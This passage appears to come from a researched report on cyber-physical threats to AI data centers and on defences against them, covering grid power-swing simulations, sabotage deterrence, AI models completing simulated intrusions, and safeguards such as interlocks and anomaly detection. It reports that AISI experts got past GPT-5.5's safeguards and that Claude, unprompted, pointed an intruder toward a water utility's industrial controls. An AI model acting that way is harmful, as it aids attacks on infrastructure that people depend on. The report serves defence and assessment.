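With 200 GPUs, the simulated ratio was 0.46, so each swing was about 4% as large as the last. At a ratio of −0.27, each swing is almost six times as large as the last, but this growth can't continue for long because equipment reaches its limits or protective devices disconnect it.

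The researchers also ran much smaller hardware tests on an 8 kW system with six GPUs, household appliances and a solar inverter that supplied about 40% of the power. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation. The UPS absorbed more, but it also turned some of the variation into slower distortion that reached the grid side. The voltage inside the UPS became about six times as uneven, which exceeded a manufacturer's suggested limit. The tests confirmed that a workload can distort the current beyond a UPS, but they did not reproduce the runaway swings in the simulation.

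In the study's most extreme result, from another simulation, disturbing 2% of the load on a model of the European transmission grid led to a chain of failures that cut off 81% of the load. The Virginia event is a reason for caution about this figure, since a real grid lost 1,500 MW of load without any such chain. That event isn't a direct test of the simulation, because 1,500 MW was a smaller share of that grid's load and the faults were different.

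An attack of this kind might be hard to notice because the meters data centers normally use average their readings over time, which hides fast changes. Detection improved considerably when the researchers added dedicated sensors to the power equipment. They recommend batteries, capacitors and filters to absorb the swings, and software to detect large groups of GPUs changing their work at the same time.

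### A data center with its own solar farm

An attacker may need more than control of the computing workload to destabilize even a small grid. Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated a solar farm, a battery and a grid connection that served an AI data center of roughly 20 kW. The simulated attacker could send unusually compute-heavy requests to the AI service and had also broken into the system that updates the solar inverter's settings.

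The attack made the simulated system unstable only when it changed both the load and the inverter. The researchers measured stability by a growth rate, which is negative if disturbances shrink and positive if they grow. At one moment in the simulation, the rate was −1.317 per second when the attacker changed only the load, −0.341 when it changed only the inverter, and +0.734 when it changed both. At +0.734 per second, a disturbance would double in size about every 0.94 seconds (ln 2 ÷ 0.734).

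The attack also depended on sunlight and demand, which the attacker couldn't predict exactly. The researchers tested 7,200 minutes (five days) under many possible conditions. The combined attack could cause instability under at least one set of conditions in about two-thirds of those minutes, but it could do so across at least 90% of the likely range of conditions in only 41 minutes (0.6%).

All of these results come from simulation. The researchers modeled the load using electrical measurements from a university data center, but they assumed, without testing it on a real AI service, that an attacker could change the load by up to 15%. In the worst simulated case, the inverter's frequency swung between about 38 and 61 hertz on a 50-hertz system. Real inverters would normally disconnect long before reaching 38 hertz, so the attack would probably cut off the solar power rather than cause ever-larger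 swings. Whether the data center then stopped would depend on its battery and grid connection.

The study is weaker evidence for an attack through the workload alone than it may seem, because the attacker had to breach a control system. Securing the inverter would have prevented every case of instability that the researchers found.

### From a simulation to a real site

*Bit2Watt*'s most severe result assumes that 1,000 GPUs change their power draw at exactly the same time. The researchers acknowledge that this would be difficult, and in another simulation small timing errors reduced the swing by about a fifth. They suggest that an attacker could compensate by using more GPUs.

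Measurements at Meta by Ardestani and colleagues suggest a bigger obstacle, because GPUs in the same synchronized training job reached peak power milliseconds apart. These differences hardly matter for the slow swings of ordinary training, but they would cancel most of the much faster swings in *Bit2Watt*. An attacker would therefore have to coordinate the GPUs more precisely than a normal training job does.

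The simulated GPUs' power may also have swung too widely. In the researchers' formula, it falls below zero for part of each cycle, as if the GPUs were sending electricity back to the grid, which they can't do. Unless the formula is a misprint, the simulation exaggerates the disturbance, and the figures of 46.8% and −0.27 are probably too pessimistic even for the small system it describes.

It is harder to estimate how much a real site would filter the swings. The 8 kW test used one small UPS, and the units in a large data center may respond differently. Filtering also works better on fast changes than on slow ones, so the tests provide little evidence about the large, slow swings that training already produces. Rack storage and minimum power levels are better protection against those.

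A small, weak grid is the most realistic of the assumptions. Most large AI sites connect to a grid with many spinning generators, where 1,000 GPUs would make almost no difference, but some run partly or entirely on their own power. Ordinary AI workloads, not attacks, caused the broken engine cranks and cracked turbines that power experts described to Malik. These failures show that a workload can break the equipment that powers it, though they don't confirm *Bit2Watt*'s results, which involve solar inverters rather than gas engines and turbines. An operator with its own generators therefore has good reason to limit how quickly any job can change its power use, even if it trusts every customer.

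## Who might attack, and whether AI gives them the missing skill

States, criminals and activists all have reasons to stop an AI data center, and AI models can now do much of the hacking that such an attack might require. There is far less evidence that AI can supply process knowledge, which an attacker would need to cause lasting damage.

Most public information about possible attackers comes from threat assessments, which rely on interviews, surveys and secondhand accounts. Some leave out the details a reader would need to check them. These assessments are weaker evidence than a laboratory test or a review of a real outage, but they may include information that no company would publish.

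### Who would want to stop a data center

A government might want to slow a rival's AI development, weaken its military or put pressure on it in a crisis. The attacking government can prepare for years, as Volt Typhoon appears to have done, and may prefer an outage that looks like an accident.

Governments already treat data centers as targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). These were physical attacks during a war, so they aren't evidence of how well a cyber-physical attack would work.

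Criminals want money, so they have more reason to lock a cooling controller than to wreck a chiller. A victim will usually pay only if payment gets its equipment working again. At the earlier estimate of $250,000 an hour, three days of downtime would cost a site with 83,000 GPUs about $18 million, which might persuade its owner to pay. But criminals can already stop a business by encrypting its servers, which requires no knowledge of cooling and works on many more victims.

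Activists usually want to get attention or stop AI development. Protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

Insiders may work for any of these groups or have grievances of their own. They are especially dangerous because they start with access to the plant and may already understand it, as Vitek Boden did in Maroochy. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as common as breaches by outsiders. Many of the insider breaches presumably involved data rather than cooling or power, so the ratio may not hold for attacks that shut down a data center.

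The think tank prepared its report with graduate researchers at Columbia University, mostly from published sources. The report cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. The increase is evidence of growing concern, but not of more attacks. Companies don't have to report most intrusions, so outsiders can't tell how common attempted sabotage is.

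An attacker could also target a utility that a data center depends on. The American Security Project says most water systems serving large groups of data centers are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff, and that researchers have done little work on their security. Losing the water supply would matter most at sites with evaporative cooling towers, which constantly need new water. A site with closed loops and dry coolers could probably run much longer without it.

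### A cheap attack with a long outage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for more than six months. The report comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security.

The brothers interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. In November 2024 they visited a data center with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel. One of the operators estimated the cost of the attack, assuming the attacker already had the necessary parts. The site's security lead estimated the repair time: "A year? Six months at least."

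Neither estimate came from a test. Harris and Harris also redacted the method and the component involved, so engineers can't check whether a spare or a temporary connection would shorten the outage. The redactions are reasonable if the weakness is real, but readers then have to rely on the judgment of a few unnamed people.

The attack appears to be physical, since the brothers describe it under physical security and call it a strike. It is relevant here mainly because of the repair time, which would be just as long if a cyberattack destroyed the same component. The brothers present no evidence that a cyberattack could destroy it.

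Comparing $30,000 with $2 billion also exaggerates the imbalance, because the attack would stop the facility rather than destroy all of it. If the owner spreads the $2 billion over five years of use, six months of downtime wastes about $200 million, which is still nearly 7,000 times the cost of the attack.

The brothers told TIME that national security officials and data center operators had described a real attempted attack on one unnamed component. If it had succeeded, it would have taken a similar site offline for months, Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. TIME saw only a redacted version of the report. The outside expert TIME quoted, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supported the brothers' concern about stolen technology but did not address sabotage.

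One operator the brothers interviewed said "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the least expensive versions of the attack. The brothers recommend that data center builders consult people with experience of sabotage during the design stage. This seems sensible even if the six-month figure is too high, because changes are much cheaper before construction.

### Hidden components

Chinese companies make many of the parts that American data centers use for power and cooling. Harris and Harris mention transformers, generators and UPSs, and the American Security Project names two Chinese suppliers of liquid-cooling technology. This dependence on Chinese industry is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the parts.

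Harris and Harris also say that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". That claim appears to be based on a story from CBN, an American Christian broadcaster, rather than a published technical examination.

Other evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials had seized a large Chinese-made transformer at a US port and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories. The government has not published what engineers found. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Its anonymous sources did not name the manufacturers. A manufacturer might install such a radio for sabotage, or it might install one for remote maintenance and document it badly.

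There are reasons to doubt that hidden sabotage devices are common. A manufacturer caught installing them would probably lose much of its export business, and an attacker can often use ordinary software flaws instead, which are easier to deny. But few buyers take their equipment apart to look, so a lack of discoveries is weak evidence that nothing is there. Even if experts examined 100 randomly chosen units and found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of units were compromised (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%). That also assumes the experts would recognize a hidden device.

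China could hurt a rival's data centers by delaying replacement parts after an attack, even if it had hidden nothing in them. Harris and Harris predict that delivery times for Chinese components will lengthen mysteriously, and say this will be a sign that China is diverting them to its own projects. But the AI construction boom would also lengthen delivery times, so longer waits alone would be weak evidence of diversion. Keeping spare parts in stock would help whatever the cause of the delay.

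### Sabotage between rival states

Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia, diagrammed how countries might compete over AI. As a country expands its AI industry, it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, but new supplies arrive after a delay that differs for each resource. A rival can try to make any of these shortages worse by using drones, launching cyberattacks or stirring up local opposition to new data centers and the power and water projects that serve them.

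The model has no numbers yet, and Clancy and Naugle call it preliminary. It also assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power, so it can't show how likely sabotage is. It mainly helps explain why a country would lose most from damage to whatever takes longest to replace.

A much-debated argument holds that the threat of such sabotage could make the world safer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers. The argument has four premises:

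- A country that built superintelligence alone might dominate the rest of the world or lose control of what it had built. Its rivals would see both outcomes as intolerable.
- Rivals would find out about the project before it succeeded.
- They would be able and willing to disrupt it. Hendrycks and his coauthors describe a series of steps that begins with quiet interference by insiders or hackers. Open cyberattacks on chip cooling and nearby power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on data centers.
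- Governments that expected this would not rush to build superintelligence in the first place.

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if an attack would delay it for long enough. Suppose that rushing would gain a country six months, and that a rival's sabotage has a 50% chance of working. The expected loss would exceed the gain only if successful sabotage delayed the project by more than 12 months. If each successful attack stopped the pumps for a week, the rival would need about 26 of them to cause six months of delay, and the developer would probably improve its defenses after the first.

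Cyber-physical attacks are a weak deterrent if they only stop equipment, but the ability to destroy large transformers or similar equipment would make them a much stronger one.

### Objections to the deterrence argument

A rival might not know when to act. A satellite can photograph a large data center but can't show what its chips are computing, and a breakthrough in software might need no new building. Supporters can reply that spies would supply the missing information. Harris and Harris believe that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab, but they don't publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge that claim.

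The country under attack has a similar problem, because a failed chiller looks much the same whether or not someone sabotaged it. Covert sabotage can still cause delay, but it won't deter a developer who blames faulty equipment. Mistaking an accident for sabotage could be worse. If a failure like the one in Sydney happened during a crisis, a government might blame a rival and retaliate. A rival that wanted its sabotage to work as a warning would have to reveal its involvement, which would also invite retaliation.

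An attack on a data center could start a war between nuclear powers. A rival could reduce that danger by beginning with small, reversible disruptions and leaving time to negotiate, but these would also cause less delay and be a weaker deterrent. The drone strikes in the Gulf don't show whether an attack would start a war, because Iran was already at war when it carried them out.

A developer could also spread its computing across many sites. If a project used five equal sites and sabotage closed one for six months, the project would lose only 10% of its computing for the year. A rival would have to attack several sites at once to cause a long delay. But a training run is harder to coordinate when it is divided among distant sites, and each site would still be a large building with a visible power supply. If the sites shared the same equipment, one method of attack might work at all five,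 which would weaken the protection.

Harris and Harris instead want to deter sabotage. They propose making data centers secure enough that the US could identify anyone who sabotaged one and credibly threaten to retaliate. If that worked, rivals would be less able to restrain an American project by threatening sabotage. Whether this would make the world safer depends on how dangerous the project is, so people who agree about data center security can still disagree about deterrence. Most protection for cooling and power is worthwhile either way, because it also guards against criminals, activists and disgruntled employees, who play no part in deterrence between governments.

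### AI models on simulated networks

If cyber-physical attacks are rare because few people have the skills to carry them out, AI could make them more common. Some of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company's office network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

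In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the office range, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It failed the industrial range, Cooling Tower. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't show that the model would be bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

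In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent.

A low success rate would matter less to an attacker who could keep trying. At 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Repeated attempts would be harder at a real plant, because a failed one may alert the staff. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

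In October, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells AI-based security products, published stronger results from an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models had not seen the systems before, and they adapted when something blocked them.

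This is the closest published test of whether AI can operate an unfamiliar plant. Booz Allen had a commercial interest in the answer because, as ExecutiveBiz notes, it launched a product to mislead AI attackers alongside its report. Making a machine move is also much easier than predicting what will break it.

### Better-defended office networks

The newest models are much better at the kind of work that stopped the early Mythos Preview. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

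The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or other active defenders. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Zero Energy was an office network, so the result is not direct evidence about attacks on cooling or power. It still matters because many past attacks on industrial plants began on office computers. AISI does not appear to have published results for these newer models on Cooling Tower. They would probably do better there than the early Mythos Preview did, since its main difficulty was with IT, but they might not succeed every time.

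AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can finish on their own, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI warns that only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limits well.

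How soon ordinary criminals get these abilities depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. If the older gap applied to the May result on Cooling Tower, an open-weight model would match that result between November 2026 and March 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the more recent advances.

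Safeguards on other models may also fail. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organizations. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the attack and write software, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data.

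During an intrusion at a water utility, Claude found a system on the office network for managing industrial equipment and recommended it as a valuable target, although the intruder had not asked it to look for one. The attempts to log in failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that anyone reached the utility's controls.

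The techniques were mostly well known. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* puts more weight on how quickly the AI models turned public information into a working attack. According to SecurityWeek, software that would have taken days or weeks to develop took hours.

Claude gave the intruder an idea rather than process knowledge. Someone who breaks into a data center operator to steal model weights might have no interest in chillers until an AI assistant points out the building management system, so operators can't rely on thieves to overlook cooling controls. But the login protection worked even though an AI had chosen the target and directed the attempts, so ordinary security measures are still useful against such attackers.

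Dragos also cautioned that real adversaries could not, at the time, use AI to carry out industrial attacks by itself. The later laboratory results make such attacks more plausible, but there is still no public case of one.

### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

On August 19, 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at widely used Siemens S7 PLCs. The scripts looked like legitimate monitoring tools, according to the NSA (2026). The targets included manufacturers and companies in energy, water and chemicals.

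A summary from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Some of the scripts could change a controller's program as well as read it, so the activity was more serious than looking for exposed devices. Some press coverage made it sound more destructive than the summary does. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* described attacks on critical infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

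According to the advisory, as reported by TechRadar, AI greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools. Speed alone could make outages more common. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stopping any one site and has time to try five, the chance of at least one outage is about 5%. If AI lets the same attacker try 50 sites with the same 1% chance at each, it rises to about 39%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that defenders don't learn from the early ones. Isolating controllers from the internet, as the advisory recommends, would reduce both the number of sites an attacker could try and the chance of success at each.

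### Whether AI can supply process knowledge

There has been no confirmed shutdown of a data center through its cooling or power controls, probably because large data centers are harder to get into, states fear retaliation and criminals have easier ways to make money. A shortage of attackers who understand how these systems work can't explain it, because simply stopping equipment takes very little of that knowledge. Of the three likely reasons, AI has most weakened the first, the difficulty of getting in.

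The need for process knowledge probably helps explain why attacks so rarely destroy equipment. An AI model may contain more general knowledge about chillers than most intruders have, since manuals and textbooks are public. But an attacker who wants to wreck a particular chiller also needs to know how the operator has set it up, which interlocks work independently and what the staff will do when a reading changes. Manuals don't contain this information, so the attacker would have to steal it or learn it by watching the plant, and both take time and risk discovery.

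The attacker would also have trouble checking the plan. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested their worm on real centrifuges. An AI model without data on how the plant responds may give wrong answers that sound certain. A detailed computer model like Frontier's could make checking easier for an intruder who stole it. Operators who build such models should protect them as carefully as they protect their engineering drawings.

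None of the published tests measures this kind of understanding well. AISI's range has only seven steps, and Booz Allen's published results concern reaching and moving equipment. To test it without attacking anything, researchers could give a model the documents for a laboratory cooling plant, ask it to predict the temperatures and pressures after a harmless change, and compare its answers with measurements and with the predictions of engineers who had never worked there. If the model's predictions were much closer to the measurements than the engineers' were, a shortage of experts would no longer be much protection.

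## Defences and rules, and the evidence that they work

Separate networks and tight control of remote access keep out many attackers, especially those looking for easy targets. A data center also needs protection that works after someone gets in. The best candidates are simple devices that don't depend on the control network, such as a mechanical switch that restores the flow of cooling water. European law covers some of this equipment and British law is moving toward covering it, but American law mostly leaves its protection to the owner.

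### Keeping attackers out

The most basic defense is to put chillers, coolant distribution units (CDUs) and switchgear on their own network, with a firewall that allows only a few approved connections. Someone who breaks into an office computer then can't send commands directly to a pump. Many companies have done this only partly. Forescout found that just 13% of operational technology (OT) network segments were fully isolated, and that OT devices often shared a segment with other business equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*).

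Attackers can enter even a well-separated network through its connections. The training institute SANS surveyed 696 industrial security professionals for a report published in November 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 31% of the incidents they described involved login details shared between IT and OT, and 24% involved a flaw in a firewall or another device at the network's edge. Separate passwords cost very little, but firewalls need regular updates, which operators have to schedule around the plant's operations.

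A one-way data link, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall. It has a light source on the plant's side and a light detector on the office side, so readings can leave but no command can come back. But engineers then have to go to the control room to change a set point, and suppliers can't fix equipment or grid operators discharge the site's batteries remotely. A diode also doesn't protect against a forgotten cellular modem or an infected USB drive like the ones that carried Stuxnet.

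Sites that need outside help can restrict remote maintenance. Staff keep the supplier's connection off until a technician asks for it, then open it for one job, require a password and a second proof of identity, and record the session. In SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), unauthorized outside access accounted for half of incidents, but only 13% of organizations had fully put stronger access controls in place. The approval step can delay an urgent repair. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has already taken over the supplier's computer, so each supplier should be able to reach only the machines it maintains.

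Authenticated protocols prevent controllers from accepting commands from just anyone. The sender attaches a digital signature to each command, and the controller ignores commands without a valid one. To use these protocols, owners have to replace many older devices and manage the keys, and an expired certificate can cut off a legitimate controller when it is needed. Signatures don't help if the attacker controls a computer that is allowed to sign, such as the engineering computer that the Triton attackers took over.

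Supplier checks are meant to catch tampering before equipment arrives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 security experts, lists tampering with cooling and power systems among the threats that defenders neglect. It recommends identifying which parts come from China and sourcing them from more trusted countries. This could reduce deliberate tampering, but it would not have prevented the software flaws in the Vertiv and Trane products described earlier, which were ordinary mistakes.

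In a SANS survey reported by Hinton, 58% of organizations said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Only 20% had a fully working program for supply-chain cyber risk. A data center could buy controllers from two makers so that one flaw doesn't stop every hall, but its staff would then have to learn, update and stock parts for both.

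### Limiting harm after a break-in

A hard-wired interlock is a circuit of switches and relays with no program to alter, so it would have kept working despite the changes the Iran-linked group made to American controllers. Interlocks need regular testing because a stuck switch looks the same as a working one that has never had to trip.

Protective switches can also trip when nothing is wrong, which stops a training run if the trip cuts power to the servers. Engineers therefore often use three switches and act when any two agree. If each has a 1% chance of failing when needed and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. The failures would not be independent if the same dirty water clogged three identical switches.

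Limits on accepted settings are cheaper. A controller can refuse a set point that is outside a safe range or changes too quickly. This stops crude sabotage and typing errors, but not an intruder who can rewrite the controller's program, or harmful commands within the limits. The French supermarkets' controllers would probably have accepted the command to defrost even with such limits, because defrosting is one of their normal functions. Operators may also need an unusual setting in an emergency. They could allow it with a key switch on the equipment, provided someone turns the switch back afterwards.

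Some sensors bypass the control network. In Data Center Post, Schumacher recommends sensors that have their own wiring and can measure the flow and pressure in a pipe and the current in a motor. He says, correctly, that nobody can falsify these signals through a compromised controller, but someone could still tamper with a sensor on site or break into the network that carries its readings. The sensors also need calibration, and they only raise an alarm, so a person or another system has to act on it.

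### A false reading and a flow switch

Suppose a CDU cools the 130 kW rack from the earlier examples through a loop that holds 100 kg of water. The CDU's temperature sensor starts to report that the coolant is colder than it is. The controller responds correctly to the wrong reading and closes the facility water valve over 30 seconds. If cooling falls in proportion to the flow of facility water, the coolant will be 20 °C warmer about 80 seconds after the valve starts to close, while the operator's screen still shows nothing wrong.

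The facility-water pipe could also have a flow switch, a small paddle that the moving water pushes. The switch is wired directly to a relay that opens a second valve, on a bypass around the first. In this example, the flow drops to half its normal rate after 15 seconds, which trips the switch. The relay waits five seconds in case the dip is momentary, and the bypass valve then takes ten seconds to open fully.

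Over those 30 seconds, the loop misses the equivalent of ten seconds of full cooling:

130,000 watts × 10 seconds ÷ 419,000 joules per °C = 3.1 °C

The rack keeps computing because the switch measures flow, which the false temperature reading can't hide. The relay has to stay latched until someone resets it at the CDU, or the bypass would close again as soon as the flow recovered. With the bypass open, the coolant may run colder than intended, which wastes energy and could cause condensation, so staff still need to find the fault.

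The same switch would do nothing if an attacker turned off the CDU's own pumps or the site's chillers, because facility water would still be flowing past the paddle. The site would also need another flow switch on the rack's loop, an independent thermostat on the facility water, and a backup source of cold water, such as a storage tank. If an installer connected the flow switch only to the main controller, an intruder who rewrote the controller's program could bypass the switch.

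### Consequence-driven engineering

Operators can't fit a backup to every valve, so they have to choose what to protect. Most security programs start with a list of weaknesses and fix those with the highest severity scores. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which ran the Aurora test, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering that starts instead with the consequences an attack could have.

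It has four phases. Managers and engineers first agree on the few physical events that would do the organization the most harm. They then map the equipment, software, suppliers, people and documents involved in each event. Next they work out how an attacker would cause each event, including the access and knowledge needed. Finally they change the plant so that the events can't happen, or would do much less harm, preferably with physical engineering rather than more software.

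In the earlier table of losses, the failure of a transformer that supplied half the site caused the loss of about 1,000 times as many GPU-hours as a week without pumps in one hall. Judged by expected loss, the transformer deserves as much attention even if its failure is 1,000 times less likely. A team using INL's method might fit it with a temperature relay that has no network port, add a connection that lets another transformer carry part of the load, and buy a spare. If the team instead worked down a list of severity scores, it might spend the same month updating network cards.

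There is little evidence that the method works. INL first tried it in a pilot with the utility Florida Power & Light, and most public accounts come from people who developed or promote it. These accounts describe the method but don't measure how many attacks or outages it has prevented, which would be very hard to do for such rare events. The method also takes a lot of senior engineers' time and can't protect against an event that nobody thinks of, and the finished maps would be extremely useful to an attacker.

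### Checking readings against physics

Software can look for false readings by comparing them with each other. By the heat relation given earlier, coolant flowing through a 130 kW rack at 3 kg a second should warm by about 10 °C. If the display shows a rise of 2 °C, at least one reading is wrong, although we can't tell which one from the calculation alone.

Many tests of this idea use data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research at a university in Singapore. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on how the plant's readings normally change together. An attack was under way in 98% of the moments the network flagged as abnormal, but the network flagged only 68% of the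 moments under attack.

The 98% would be lower in practice, because attacks filled about 12% of the test period and are rarer at a working plant. Working backward from these figures gives a false-flag rate of about 0.16% of normal moments. With one reading a second, a plant that nobody is attacking would get roughly 140 flags a day, all of them false. They might arrive in a few clusters, which would be manageable, but staff who see false alarms every day may stop checking them.

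An operator can reduce false alarms by raising a detector's threshold, but that lets an attacker do more without being detected. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) argues that the best measure of a detector is how far an attacker who understands it can push the process without setting it off, for a given rate of false alarms. By that measure, cooling is a more encouraging case. If a detector ignores errors of up to 1 °C, an attacker can hide an error of that size, which most racks would tolerate.

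AI training may be a hard case because the chips' power swings within seconds and the coolant's temperature follows more slowly. Comparing the two at a single instant would produce constant false alarms. Averaging over a minute would remove most of them but use up nearly all the time available to protect the rack. The model also becomes less accurate as pumps wear and engineers change the plant. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists such drift among the risks of using AI in OT, along with bypassed safety processes.

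SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarizes findings by Dragos, says that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have even basic monitoring. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey found 41% of their incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. Detection within a day is far too slow to save an overheating rack, but it can catch an intruder who is still studying the plant.

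### Readiness to run by hand

*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the SANS respondents said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% or so presumably said no.

The large share of "don't know" answers may be the most important result. SANS separately asked senior security executives how their plants would manage if an attacker took over all the company's ordinary IT. Everyone who answered expected production to continue, and 38% expected it to continue indefinitely. The questions were different, and SANS didn't say how many executives replied, so the results don't prove the executives wrong. But only 14% reported routine technical testing, and only 58% required plant managers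 and frontline operators to attend their exercises. Jason Christopher, who wrote the report, cautioned against treating untested assumptions as capabilities.

The results of an earlier SANS Institute survey look more positive. In 2023, 56% of respondents said they had documented and practised a plan to run their systems in a reduced or manual way during an incident. The figures don't necessarily show that readiness has fallen since then, because a plan that works for an afternoon may not work for two days.

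The 2026 SANS survey, which seven security vendors sponsored, covered industries such as energy, water and manufacturing, so its answers can't be applied directly to AI data centers. Data center technicians may be better at restarting equipment, because they practice for power failures. Their task is also different, because a liquid-cooled hall needs a manual restart rather than days of manual operation. An operator can find out whether its night shift could manage a manual restart only by having that shift attempt one.

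### Recovery

Staff can rebuild a system that an intruder has erased or altered if they have a clean copy of every controller's program on storage that isn't connected to any network. They have to update the copy after every change. Operators should also keep several dated versions, because the newest may include the tampering if the intruder was inside for months. Backups helped the smaller Polish heat plant and the town of Braham recover quickly. Recovery can take much longer without preparation. In the 2026 SANS survey, 31% of ransomware incidents stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months.

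Spare parts are expensive only for the largest equipment. At $3 per GPU-hour, the two-year transformer failure in the earlier table would cost about $2.2 billion. A spare that cost $5 million to buy and store, and prevented that whole loss, would be worth having if the chance of needing it over its life were more than about 1 in 440. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because GPUs lose value as they age and installing the spare takes time. Spare controllers are cheap, but they help only if staff keep them off the network and have the right programs to load.

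Some survey evidence supports testing restarts. SANS asked how soon respondents could restore their most critical facility after an attack that required manual operation or a complete rebuild of its controls. Overall, 27% said within a day, compared with 46% among organizations that tested their plans at least once a year and had built control systems into their disaster planning. These are estimates rather than measured recoveries, and the better-prepared organizations may also have simpler plants or larger budgets. Hinton cites a finding by the data-backup company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

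A proper test that takes one of Meta's 20 halls offline for eight hours would lose about 33,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000. Losing the entire site for one extra day would cost $6 million, so the test pays for itself if it has better than a 1 in 60 chance of preventing that loss. The restart is the riskiest part because it can itself break something, and it is better to discover that in a single hall at a chosen time.

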